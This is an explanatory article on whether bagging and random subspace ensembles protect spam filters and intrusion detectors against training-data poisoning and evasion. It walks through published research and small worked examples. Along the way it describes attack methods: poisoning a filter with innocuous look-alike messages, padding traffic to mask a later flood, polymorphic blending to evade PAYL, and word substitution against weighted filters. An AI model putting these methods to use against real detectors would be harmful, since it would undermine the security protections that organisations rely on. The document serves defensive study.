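# Bagging and random subspace ensembles as defenses against training-set poisoning

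## How detectors learn, how they are poisoned, and how the two ensembles are built

Bagging and the random subspace method are two ways to build an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one decision by a fixed rule. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, using a rule learned from examples. In the 1990s, Leo Breiman proposed bagging and Tin Kam Ho proposed the random subspace method, both to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary data. Around 2010, a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy began studying whether these methods would also protect security software against tampering, including poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that a detector learns the wrong thing.

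### Where the training data come from

A learning spam filter is trained on messages labelled "spam" or "good". *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes how SpamBayes, a popular filter, learns from them. For each word, SpamBayes calculates the share of spam messages and the share of good messages that contain it. The word's raw score is the spam share divided by the sum of the two shares. The score is 1 for a word found only in spam, 0 for a word found only in good mail, and 0.5 for a word equally common in both. SpamBayes then moves the score towards a preset value, most strongly for words that appear in few training messages. To classify a new message, it uses a statistical test to combine the scores of the most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message "spam" if the number is above 0.9,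 "good" if it is 0.15 or lower, and "unsure" otherwise.

Spam changes from month to month, so an organization has to retrain its filter, perhaps every week, on the mail its users have received. Some of that mail comes from attackers. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption, and such contamination is hard to prevent. If the organization retrains on all mail, the training set includes everything the attacker sends. If somebody labels a training set by hand, it still includes the attacker's messages, correctly marked as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes doesn't reliably keep them out either, because the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

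Intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins, often learn without labels. *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* describes one such detector, PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo built at Columbia University. PAYL reads the payload, the content part of each network packet, and counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. During training, it stores the average frequency of each value and how much that frequency varies, with a separate profile for each service and payload length. To score a new payload, PAYL takes the difference between each byte value's frequency and its stored average, divides it by the usual variation, and adds up the results. It raises an alert if the total exceeds a threshold. PAYL can also keep updating its profiles and gradually reduce the weight of old traffic, so that the profiles follow changes in normal use.

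Anyone who can send packets to the server can therefore contribute to the profile of "normal". Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues note in *Casting out Demons* that most realistic data sets already contain attacks and are too large to clean by hand, so the operator cannot easily start from a clean sample. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a detector that trains continuously also gives an attacker repeated chances to influence its rule, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

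The labels on the attacker's training samples affect what the attack can achieve. If the attacker's messages always enter the training set as spam, they can make legitimate words look like signs of spam, but can't easily make spam words look legitimate. Roughly the reverse is true for a detector like PAYL, which treats its training traffic as normal. An attacker can make malicious traffic look normal, but has trouble making normal traffic look malicious.

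### Poisoning and evasion

Most learning methods assume that future data will resemble the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that an attacker can break this assumption by controlling either some of the training data or the data that arrives afterwards.

In their example of poisoning, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some time before the campaign, he sends a harmless message with the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present treats the two messages as identical. If it retrains with the harmless message labeled as good mail, the later pitch is more likely to get through. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain in time, and it works less well if the pitch is full of words that strongly indicate spam.

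In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to get past a detector that has already been trained, without altering the training data. The same spammer might write "timepiece" instead of "watch", or pad the pitch with words that are common in ordinary correspondence.

Older papers call poisoning a "causative" attack and place evasion among the "exploratory" attacks. The terms can be confusing, because authors also say that a poisoned detector lets an attacker "evade" it. Poisoning and evasion differ in whether the attacker has changed the training set. Some attacks combine the two. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples with a particular pattern in the training data and later adds that pattern to the inputs he wants misclassified.

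### False alarms and missed attacks

An attacker may want a detector to let particular malicious inputs through. Barreno and colleagues call this an integrity attack, and the watch seller's preparatory message is one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives another example, in which the detector looks for unusual surges of traffic across a large network. During the training period, the attacker adds irregular extra traffic along the route they plan to flood. The detector learns that traffic on this route varies a great deal, so the later flood stands out less.

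An availability attack aims to make the detector unusable, usually through false alarms. The attacker sends spam that also contains ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts keeping legitimate mail out of the inbox. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a contractor might do this to keep rival bids from reaching a customer. A spammer can also benefit, because a user who keeps losing real mail may switch the filter off and then see all the advertisements. Barreno and colleagues tie availability attacks mainly to false alarms, whereas Huang and colleagues count both false alarms and missed detections if there are enough to make the system useless.

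Poisoning can serve either aim, while evasion, as defined above, serves only to get something past the detector. A defense that weakens poisoning used for one aim may therefore do little against poisoning used for the other.

### Five e-mails and four words

A small table can show how both ensembles work. Each row is a training message, and each middle column records whether a word is present (1) or absent (0). The attacker sent row 5.

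| Row | buy | watch | meeting | report | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | spam |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | spam |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | good |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | good |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | spam |

Row 5 is correctly labeled as spam, but it does damage by raising the spam scores of the office words it contains. This example uses the raw SpamBayes score for each word and, to keep the arithmetic short, scores a message as the plain average over its words, with anything above 0.5 counting as spam. Adding row 5 raises the score of "meeting" from 0 to 0.25 and that of "report" from 0 to 0.40. "Report" is the rarer word and its score rises more, which matches a remark by Huang and colleagues that rare words are the most vulnerable because so little evidence supports their scores.

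Suppose a colleague sends a legitimate message containing "meeting" and "report". A single classifier trained on all five rows gives it a score of (0.25 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.325. This single classifier is the base classifier, which researchers compare with an ensemble. The classifiers inside the ensemble are its members.

### Bagging draws rows

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, coined the name as a contraction of "bootstrap aggregating". For a training set of N rows, the procedure is:

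1. Draw one row at random, giving every row the same chance of 1/N, and put it back.
2. Repeat until there are N draws. The result is a bootstrap replicate, a training set of the original size in which some rows appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train one member on that replicate.
4. Go back to the start for the next member, until there are enough of them (Breiman used 50 for classification).
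5. Give each new input to all the members and combine their outputs.

Here are three replicates the procedure might produce from the toy table, with the score each member would give the colleague's message.

| Member | Rows drawn | Copies of row 5 | "meeting" | "report" | Message score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |

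Member A's training sample does not include the attacker's message, so it gives the colleague's message a clean score. Member B is worse off than the base classifier because its sample contains two copies of row 5 and, by chance, omits row 3, the only good message that contains "report".

With five rows, the chance that a given row is missing from a replicate is (4/5)^5, or about 0.33. For large training sets, Breiman gives about 0.37. A single poisoned row is therefore absent from roughly a third of the members, though few members will be free of poison when many rows are poisoned. Each row still appears once per replicate on average, so plain bagging leaves the poison in the ensemble but distributes it unevenly among the members, which makes them disagree.

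The equal chance of 1/N is a choice, and a defender could give suspicious rows a lower one.

### Random subspaces draw columns

Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, varied the features and left the rows alone. She worked with decision trees, classifiers that ask a series of questions about an input's features, but the method does not depend on them. Its steps are:

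1. Pick some of the features at random. In her comparison with single trees, Ho used half of them for each tree.
2. Blank out the remaining features by giving them the same constant value, such as zero, in every row.
3. Train one member on all the rows.
4. Pick a fresh set of features for the next member, and continue until there are enough members.
5. Blank out the same features in each new input before a member classifies it, then combine the outputs.

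There are six ways to choose two of the four words in the toy table. Three of them give these members:

| Member | Columns kept | Copies of row 5 | "meeting" | "report" | Message score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | buy, meeting | 1 | 0.25 | not used | 0.25 |
| E | watch, report | 1 | not used | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F | meeting, report | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |

Every member trains on row 5, the attacker's message, so adding more members will never produce one like A, whose training set lacks it. In any member that draws "report", the word has the same inflated score of 0.40 as in the base classifier. The random draw can at most leave out the harmful part of the row. For a member with only "buy" and "watch", row 5 would be identical to row 2, an ordinary piece of spam, and the member would learn nothing false from it. But that member would also have no basis for classifying a message that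 contains only "meeting" and "report".

This is usually less tidy than the toy scoring rule suggests, because that rule scores each word separately. Many classifiers set all their feature weights together, so removing one column changes the weights of the others. Poisoned rows can then affect each ensemble member somewhat differently, even though every member still trains on all of them.

Dropping columns can also make spam and good messages indistinguishable. With only "watch" and "report", rows 1 and 4 become identical even though one is spam and the other is good. Ho warned about such ambiguities and advised caution with data that have very few features. They are much less likely in a real spam filter, which uses thousands of words.

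### Averaging and voting

Both methods need a rule for turning many outputs into one. Averaging takes the mean of the members' scores and compares it with the threshold. Members A, B and C average 0.33, so the colleague's message counts as good. Majority voting first turns each score into a decision and then counts the decisions. A and C vote "good", B votes "spam", and the message again counts as good. (The average is almost the same as the base classifier's 0.325. Three hand-picked replicates can show the procedure but not whether it helps.)

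Averaging and voting can disagree. If three members give a message scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the average is 0.60, which makes the message spam, but the vote is two to one for good. Averaging lets one badly misled member change the result. Voting limits that member to a single vote however extreme its score, but the decision is wrong once more than half the members are wrong, even if each is only slightly wrong. Ho averaged the probabilities that her trees assigned to each class. For trees grown until each final branch holds training examples of only one class, this amounts to a vote, since nearly every such probability is 0 or 1.

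Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, hoped that bagging would weaken poisoned examples, reasoning that these are a kind of outlier and that resampling can reduce the influence of outliers. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, hoped instead that random subspaces and bagging would spread the ensemble's weight more evenly over the features, so that an adversary who changed a few of them at the time of use would gain less.

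## Why resampling was expected to weaken outliers, 1996 to 2004

The hope that bagging would weaken poisoned examples came from statistical work that did not consider attacks. In 1996, Breiman explained bagging as a way to reduce variance. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet explained it as a way to limit the influence of unusual training points, which bears more directly on poisoning.

### Breiman's argument from variance

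Suppose someone could collect many independent training sets and train a model on each. The models would give somewhat different predictions for the same input. Breiman compared the typical squared error of one such model with the squared error of their average. Say the right answer is 5 and two models predict 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, or 5 on average. The averaged prediction is 6, and its squared error is only 1. The difference, 4, is the variance of the two predictions, since each lies 2 away from their mean. In general:

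average squared error of the single models = squared error of the averaged prediction + variance of the predictions

Averaging therefore helps most when the predictions vary a lot. Breiman called a learning method unstable if a small change in the training data can greatly change the resulting model. Decision trees are unstable because a slightly different sample can change a tree's first yes-or-no split, and with it all the splits below. Bühlmann and Yu (2000), in *Explaining Bagging*, attributed such instability to hard decisions like these splits and showed that bagging smooths them.

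In practice there is only one training set, so bagging uses bootstrap replicates to approximate the fresh samples in this argument. Breiman acknowledged that this approximation loses some accuracy. Bagging can therefore make a stable method slightly less accurate, because the method has little variance to remove and so gains little to offset the loss.

Breiman tested bagged trees on eleven classification data sets, including heart-attack records, radar returns and satellite images. Bagging cut the error rate by 6% (diabetes records, from 25.3% to 23.9%) to 77% (Space Shuttle data, from 0.062% to 0.014%). On five data sets with numerical answers, it cut the mean squared error by 21% to 46%. Breiman did not add bad points to the data, so the results concern accuracy on ordinary data.

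Breiman's analysis of voting implies that bagging can amplify poisoning, because voting amplifies whatever most of the models predict, even if poison has changed it. He imagined an input that belongs to class 1 nine times out of ten, and a learning method that picks class 1 on 60% of training sets. A single model is then right 58% of the time, while a vote among many models is right 90% of the time. If poisoning lowered the share of models that pick class 1 to 40%, a single model would be right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%.

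### How often a replicate leaves a point out

Breiman's figure of about 0.37 for the chance that a replicate omits a given point comes from a short calculation. With n training points, each draw misses the point with probability 1 − 1/n. A full-size replicate has n independent draws, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

(1 − 1/n)^n

A bootstrap replicate of n draws from n training points misses a given point with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The logarithm of this probability is n × ln(1 − 1/n), which approaches −1 as n grows, so the probability approaches e^(−1), or about 36.8%. It is already 34.9% for ten points and 36.6% for a hundred. For a replicate of m draws, the probability is (1 − 1/n)^m, or roughly e^(−m/n).

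In a large training set, about 37% of full-size replicates omit a given point, another 37% contain it once, 18% contain it twice, and 8% contain it three or more times. Breiman also tried replicates twice the size of the training set, which omit a given point only about 14% of the time, and saw no gain in accuracy.

Breiman bagged nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give each input the label of the closest training point, on six data sets, using 100 replicates each time. The error rates did not change on any data set because the closest training point appears in about 63% of replicates, so most members return the same label as the base classifier. If an attacker planted that point, the majority vote would still return its label.

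### Grandvalet's argument from influence

Hall and Turlach directly addressed the effect of outliers on bagging in a four-page 1998 paper, *Bagging in the presence of outliers*. In *Bagging Equalizes Influence* (2004), Grandvalet argued that bagging mainly evens out how much each training point matters. This may or may not reduce variance. Biggio and colleagues later cited both papers when they proposed treating poisoned examples as outliers.

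Grandvalet measured a point's potential influence by its leverage, a standard quantity in regression. Leverage is how much the model's prediction at a training point changes when that point's target value changes by one unit. If leverage is near 1, the fitted curve moves with the point, and if it is near 0, the other points determine the prediction.

One experiment fitted a smooth curve to data that included an isolated edge point whose leverage was 0.97, and drew 1,000 bootstrap replicates. The point's leverage was zero in the replicates that omitted it and stayed close to 0.97 in the rest, however many copies they contained. Averaging over all the replicates therefore cut its leverage to about 63% of its original value.

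He then tested whether absence was responsible. First he changed the replicates so that any point that would have been missing got a small weight instead, on average less than a tenth of a normal copy's. The resulting curve was closer to the ordinary fit than to the bagged one. Next he kept the absences but reduced multiple copies to one, and the result was nearly identical to ordinary bagging. This is good evidence that bagging weakens a strong outlier by leaving it out of some ensemble members altogether, at least for flexible models of this kind.

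A second experiment used one of Breiman's simulations, with 60 training points and 30 variables. For ordinary least squares, which fits a line or plane by minimizing squared errors, bagging left the average leverage at 0.5 and halved its spread. Grandvalet then gave all the points their correct target values and corrupted one point at a time. Bagging helped greatly when the corrupted point was among the most influential and did harm when it was among the least influential. Over all points, bagging did slightly more harm than good for least squares with all 30 variables, but it helped on balance for a less stable method that first selects a single variable.

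This is fairly encouraging for a defender facing a single poisoned point, since an attacker would presumably want that point to be influential. But the same mechanism also weakens useful points. An unusual training example may be rare but legitimate, like the only good e-mail in a training set to contain the word "report". Bagging cannot distinguish such an example from a poisoned one, and Grandvalet concluded that bagging does harm when the influential points improve accuracy.

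### Why bagging cannot protect a mean

The sample mean is the simplest case in which bagging does nothing. Let w_i be the number of times point i appears in a replicate of m draws. The mean of that replicate is:

(w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n) / m

Each point has a 1/n chance of being picked at each draw, so on average w_i equals m/n. Putting that average into the formula gives (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)/n, which is the original mean. The replicate size m cancels out, so smaller replicates don't help either.

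For example, nine values of 0 and one of 10 have a mean of 1. With ten draws per replicate, about 35% of replicates miss the 10 and have a mean of 0. Others contain it twice or more and have a mean of at least 2. On average, the extra copies exactly offset the absences, so the expected bagged mean is still 1. With a limited number of replicates, the bagged mean varies slightly around 1 by chance, which gives no protection against the outlier. The curve in Grandvalet's experiment behaved differently because a second copy of the outlier had almost no further effect on it.

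Bagging would not help some of the detectors that people wanted to protect. For example, the intrusion detector PAYL stores average byte frequencies, and bagging them would return the same averages, including the attacker's contribution.

Grandvalet compared the mean with the median, the middle value of a sorted sample. He drew samples of 20 numbers from two bell curves centered on zero, one ten times as wide as the other, and varied the share that came from the wider curve. He repeated this 1,000 times for each share. The table gives the variance of each estimate, which here equals its expected squared error.

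| Share from the wide curve | Mean, bagged or not | Median | Bagged median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 20% | 1.062 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 3.565 | 1.121 | 1.544 |
| 100% | 5.020 | 6.933 | 6.143 |

With 5% contamination, the error of the mean rises more than sixfold, and bagging does not reduce it. The error of the plain median barely rises. A defender would gain far more by replacing the mean with a median than by bagging the mean.

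Bagging can make an already robust method, such as the median, less robust. The median of 20 numbers depends only on the tenth and eleventh in order, and bagging spreads some of their weight to their neighbors. This helps when the neighbors are sound, but with 70% contamination only the very middle of the sample is reliable, and the bagged median has a larger error than the plain one. For linear models, Grandvalet recommended standard robust statistics over bagging. He saw more use for bagging with complex models, where finding the influential points would take a lot of computation.

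### One distant point and a fitted line

A small regression example shows what happens when resampling weakens an outlier. Nine training points have y = 0 and x-values from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. The tenth is at x = 10, y = 10. Least squares fits a flat line to the nine points alone. Adding the tenth raises the slope to 0.99, because a line that passes near the distant point still comes quite close to the other nine.

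Bagging this line with ten draws per replicate leaves the distant point out of 0.9^10, or about 35%, of replicates, and the members trained on those have a slope of exactly 0. Nearly all the others have a slope close to 1, whether the point appears once or three times in their replicate. The average slope is therefore about 0.65. If the defender uses the median slope instead, the result is still about 1, because most members have a slope close to 1.

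With five draws per replicate, 59% of replicates (0.9^5) omit the distant point. The average slope falls to about 0.41, and the median slope is now 0 because most members are trained without that point. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, assuming many members.

| Draws per replicate | Replicates without the distant point | Average slope | Median slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.88 | about 1 |
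| 10 | 35% | 0.65 | about 1 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.52 | about 1 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.41 | 0 |

The average improves gradually as the replicates shrink, but the median does not improve until more than half the members are clean, and then the outlier's effect disappears. The better choice therefore depends on the replicate size.

Even where averaging reduces the error, it may not change a decision. Suppose a detector raises an alert when the predicted value exceeds some threshold, and the correct value at x = 5 is 0. The base model predicts about 5 there, and the average of the ten-draw members is about 3.2. Bagging removes about a third of the error, which prevents a false alarm if the threshold is 4 but not if it is 2.

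The number of members also matters. Breiman got most of his improvement from 10 replicates and wrote that using more than 25 was "love's labor lost", but he was measuring accuracy on one simulated data set. In the five-draw example, most members of a 25-member ensemble avoid drawing the distant point only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for an ensemble of 101. A defense that relies on a narrow majority therefore needs more members than Breiman's accuracy tests suggest.

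### Smaller replicates and other ways to combine

The jump in the last column of the table has a counterpart in the theory of nearest-neighbor classifiers. Hall and Samworth (2005), in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers*, proved that for large samples bagging improves these classifiers if each replicate is smaller than 69% of the training set. By the formula for missing points, a replicate of that size omits a given point with probability e^(−0.69), almost exactly one half, so smaller replicates omit it more often than they include it. Members that lack the nearest neighbor can then outvote those that contain it, which they could not do with Breiman's full-size replicates. For draws without replacement, the limit is 50%, where a given point is again absent half the time.

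Buja and Stuetzle, in *Observations on Bagging*, showed that under certain regularity assumptions, full-size replicates drawn with replacement give nearly the same bagged result as random halves of the data drawn without replacement. The two schemes can still treat an outlier differently, because a random half omits a given point 50% of the time, compared with 37% for a full-size replicate. When Grandvalet compared schemes in the 60-point simulation, drawing 63% of the points without replacement, which also omits each point 37% of the time, matched ordinary bagging slightly better than drawing half of them.

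Members trained on smaller replicates learn from less data and may be less accurate on clean inputs. But Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2014) tested bagging on two data sets with wrong class labels and found that replicates of 20% of the training-set size clearly improved its performance. At that size, a given mislabeled example is missing from about 82% of the members. Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011), in *Microbagging Estimators*, built each member from only two training points, citing bagging's equalizing effect as motivation. In the ten-point example, 36 of the 45 possible pairs leave out the distant point, so the median of the slopes through all pairs is 0.

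Statisticians also tried changing how the models' predictions were combined. In *Bagging, subagging and bragging for improving some prediction algorithms*, Bühlmann (2003) proposed "bragging" (bootstrap robust aggregating), which replaces the plain average with a robust one. Bragging improved a flexible regression method that ordinary bagging did not. Bühlmann's aim was better prediction, and the ten-point example suggests that such a rule would give limited protection against bad data, because with full-size replicates the bad data would still distort most of the models and therefore their median.

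Some rules could even favor the outlier. *Trimmed bagging* (2007) introduced a method for classifiers that drops the members with the highest error on the training points left out of their own replicates. Applied to the fitted lines, the same method would drop the clean members first. A clean member's replicate omits the distant point, so the member is tested on that point and misses it by 10. A misled member's replicate includes the distant point, so the member is tested only on points near x = 0, where its line is almost right.

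How well bagging protects against outliers depends on the learning method, the replicate size and the combining rule together. Bagging a mean and averaging the results gives no protection at any replicate size, but fitting lines to five-draw replicates and taking their median can completely remove a distant point's effect. Weighted bagging also makes suspicious points less likely to enter a replicate.

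All of this early work dealt with accidental outliers. In Grandvalet's samples, the bad numbers fell on both sides of the true mean, so they made the estimates noisier without pushing them in one direction. An attacker would put them all on the same side. Grandvalet's regression test also corrupted only one point at a time, while a spammer can send the same message hundreds of times. Grandvalet found that two neighboring outliers keep about 86% of their joint leverage after bagging, compared with 63% for one.

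## Random subspaces and bagging in spam filters, 2006 to 2010, and why those tests measured evasion

Security researchers argued that ensembles are harder to attack because an attacker has to fool more than one of the classifiers examining an input. This argument concerns evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input after training. The University of Cagliari group's tests of bagging and random subspaces up to 2010 were based on this argument, so they measured protection against evasion rather than poisoning.

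### Eleven models of web traffic

An attacker can evade PAYL, an intrusion detector that stores average byte frequencies, with a polymorphic blending attack, which re-encodes and pads a malicious payload until its byte frequencies resemble those of normal traffic. In *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, Perdisci, Gu and Lee (2006) tried to make this harder by combining 11 classifiers, each using a different representation of the payload.

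Each member counted pairs of bytes a different distance apart, from adjacent bytes up to bytes with ten others between them. Because there are 65,536 possible pairs, the researchers grouped them into 10 to 160 clusters. Each member was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples and treats anything outside it as suspicious. The ensemble raised an alert if most of its members did.

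Perdisci and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to imitate several models of normal traffic at once, "which is intuitively harder than evading just one model". They also estimated how much harder. A payload with normal frequencies of seven-byte sequences also has normal frequencies of byte pairs with gaps of zero to five, so it would evade six of the 11 members, just enough for a majority. But the known blending technique becomes less likely to succeed as the sequences it has to match get longer.

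They trained the detectors on one day of requests to their department's web server, about 384,000 packets, then measured false alarms on the next four days of traffic and detection on 18 attacks. One of the 18 was a blending attack designed to get past a version of PAYL that counts adjacent byte pairs. The table shows the false-alarm rates at which each detector caught the attacks.

| Detector | False alarms when catching 17 attacks | False alarms when catching all 18 |
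|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 4.02% |
| PAYL, adjacent pairs | 0.02% | missed one even at 11.3% |
| Ensemble of 11 | 0.004% | 0.49% |

The ensemble clearly did better against an attack designed for a different detector. Perdisci and colleagues did not build an attack against the ensemble, so their claim that it is hard to evade depends on the seven-byte estimate. One of their single classifiers, which applied PAYL's distance measure to adjacent pairs in ten clusters, caught all 18 attacks with about 0.1% false alarms. They still preferred the ensemble because they expected an attacker to adapt easily to any single classifier, but they did not test this. When they combined 11 classifiers that all used PAYL's distance measure, the ensemble was no better than its best member, probably because the members made the same mistakes.

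In *McPAD* (2009), Perdisci, Ariu and colleagues presented another ensemble of one-class classifiers for payloads. In some cases, the ensemble still detected a fairly high share of more advanced blending attacks.

### When one fake is enough

Designers of biometric systems made a similar argument, that a lock checking both a face and a fingerprint should require two fakes. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) showed that one fake can be enough.

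For example, suppose a lock scores a fingerprint and a face from 0 to 1 and opens if the average is above 0.5. An impostor with an excellent fake fingerprint scores 0.95 on the fingerprint check and 0.20 on the face check, so the average is 0.575 and the lock opens. If both scores had to be above 0.5, the lock would stay shut for the impostor, but also for a genuine user whose face was badly lit.

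How many ensemble members an attacker must fool depends on the combining rule. Fooling one may be enough under averaging, while majority voting requires fooling more than half. Only a rule that raises an alarm whenever any member does requires the attacker to fool every member that would have caught the attack.

Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues (2011) pointed out that the biometric results on single fakes assumed a worst case, in which the impostor can copy the true trait exactly. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reported that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single ones. An ensemble may well be harder to fool, but this needs testing for each design.

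### Models of an adapting spammer, 2008 and 2009

Biggio, Fumera and Roli, of the Cagliari group, wanted a firmer basis for the argument. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), they studied an ensemble with some randomness in its decision rule, which would keep the attacker from knowing exactly what to evade. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), they described the existing arguments for ensembles, including that of Perdisci and colleagues, as intuitive and qualitative. They analyzed two ways to build an ensemble for SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that runs hundreds of yes-or-no checks on a message and adds up the scores of those it triggers.

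One defense is to keep adding checks that look at new features. SpamAssassin's default threshold is 5 points, so if a message scores 7, the spammer must remove just over 2 points to get it through. If new checks then add 3 points to the disguised message, it scores almost 8, and the spammer needs a better disguise. When an experiment increased the number of checks from 119 to 619, the simulated spammer tended to gain less from adapting, because some messages were no longer worth disguising.

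The other way is to divide the existing features among several members and label a message as spam if any member does. The spammer then has to fool every member that catches the message. When the spammer could switch off one check, a single classifier missed about 70% of spam, while ensembles of 3 and 11 members missed about 35% to 45%. But when nobody was attacking, the single classifier did two to three times better than the ensembles on an error measure that counted a false alarm as 100 times worse than a missed spam message.

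*Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) also compared single classifiers with ensembles on SpamAssassin. The group later acknowledged that the any-member rule is not a standard way to combine classifiers. The rule would also be a poor defense against poisoning meant to block legitimate mail, because the attacker would need to mislead only one member.

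The random subspace method differs from both designs. Its members' feature sets overlap, and the ensemble usually averages their outputs. Adding checks gives the filter new information, and dividing the features assigns each feature to exactly one member.

### Spreading the weight over more features

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present in a message, and compares the total with a threshold. Training tends to give the largest weights to the features that best separate spam from good mail. A spammer who can guess those features will change them first. Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving too much weight to any single feature.

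Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, suggested spreading the weight more evenly, so a spammer would have to change more words. One of their methods, averaging, is almost the same as Ho's random subspace method with linear members. It averages each feature's weight over all the members, counting the weight as zero in members that left the feature out.

The average of several linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, so the finished filter runs as fast as a single classifier. Kolcz and Teo expected averaging to make the weights more even because some members would be trained without the strongest features and would therefore give larger weights to weaker ones.

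Take a filter with three features, the words "free", "offer" and "today". The weights below are invented, and each member leaves out one word.

| Classifier | "free" | "offer" | "today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Member without "today" | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Member without "offer" | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Member without "free" | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Average of the three members | 4 | 3 | 2 |

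In this example, both the base classifier and the averaged one label a message as spam if it scores above 4.5. A message with all three words scores 10 with the base classifier and 9 with the averaged one. If the spammer misspells "free", the message's score from the base classifier falls to 4 and it gets through. Its score from the averaged classifier falls only to 5, so the spammer has to disguise a second word.

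Weight evenness, written E, expresses this spread as one number. To calculate it, sort the n weights from largest to smallest, ignoring plus and minus signs. Let F(k) be the share of the total weight that belongs to the k largest. Then:

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

For the base classifier, F(1) is 6/10, F(2) is 9/10 and F(3) is 1. These add up to 2.5, so E = 2/2 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.5. For the averaged classifier, F(1) is 4/9, F(2) is 7/9 and F(3) is 1. These add up to about 2.22, so E is about 0.78. E would be 1 for three equal weights and 0 for a classifier that used only one word.

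Spreading weight evenly across features makes the most sense if the attacker's main difficulty is the number of features they have to change. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* later found that the best way to constrain a linear classifier's weights during training depends on the kind of evasion attack.

### Testing both methods on real e-mail

In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether random subspaces and bagging would each spread weight more evenly across features, and whether this would make a spam filter harder to evade. They could not derive bagging's effect on the weights mathematically. They suspected that, because each training message is missing from some bootstrap replicates, bagging might lower the average weight of the most informative features and raise that of the others.

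The experiments used TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 real e-mails from April to July 2007, about two thirds of them spam. The first 20,000 messages were used for training and the next 20,000 for testing. The features were the 20,000 most informative words in the training messages, each recorded only as present or absent. The base classifiers were logistic regression, which converts a weighted total of the features into a probability of spam, and a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide gap between the two classes.

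The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. Each member of a random subspace ensemble used 30%, 50% or 80% of the words, and each replicate in a bagging ensemble was 30%, 50% or 100% of the size of the training set. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with new random draws and averaged the results.

The tests measured detection with AUC10%, the area under the detection curve for false-positive rates up to 10%. Its maximum is 0.1. Multiplying it by 10 gives the average share of spam detected over that range, so a filter with an AUC10% of 0.0994 catches 99.4% of spam on average.

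To simulate an attack, a program altered every spam message in the test set. It went through the words in order of the size of their weights, removing words that counted towards spam and adding words that counted against it, until it reached a set number of changes. The researchers considered three levels of knowledge:

- **Full knowledge.** The attacker knows the exact order of the weights and always makes the most damaging changes. This is the worst case for the filter.
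- **Partial knowledge.** The program swaps randomly chosen pairs of words in the list, as if the attacker had made an educated guess about which ones matter most.
- **No knowledge of importance.** The program shuffles the list completely. Even this attacker still knows whether a given word counts for or against spam.

### Results for filters that use words

Before any attack, both methods usually made the weights somewhat more even. The ranges in the table cover all nine ensembles of each kind.

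| Base classifier | Measure | Alone | With bagging | With random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | E | 0.309 | 0.330–0.346 | 0.258–0.342 |
| Logistic regression | AUC10% | 0.0994 | 0.0996–0.0997 | 0.0996 |
| Support vector machine | E | 0.233 | 0.252–0.274 | 0.192–0.251 |
| Support vector machine | AUC10% | 0.0993 | 0.0995–0.0997 | 0.0992–0.0994 |

Accuracy on unaltered mail hardly changed, mostly because there was little room for improvement. Bagging made the weights more even in every setting, but random subspaces sometimes made them less even, especially with five members that each saw 30% of the words. With those settings, a word has a 0.7^5, or about 17%, chance of being left out of every member, which makes its weight zero. With 20 members the chance is below 0.1%, and the weights were more even.

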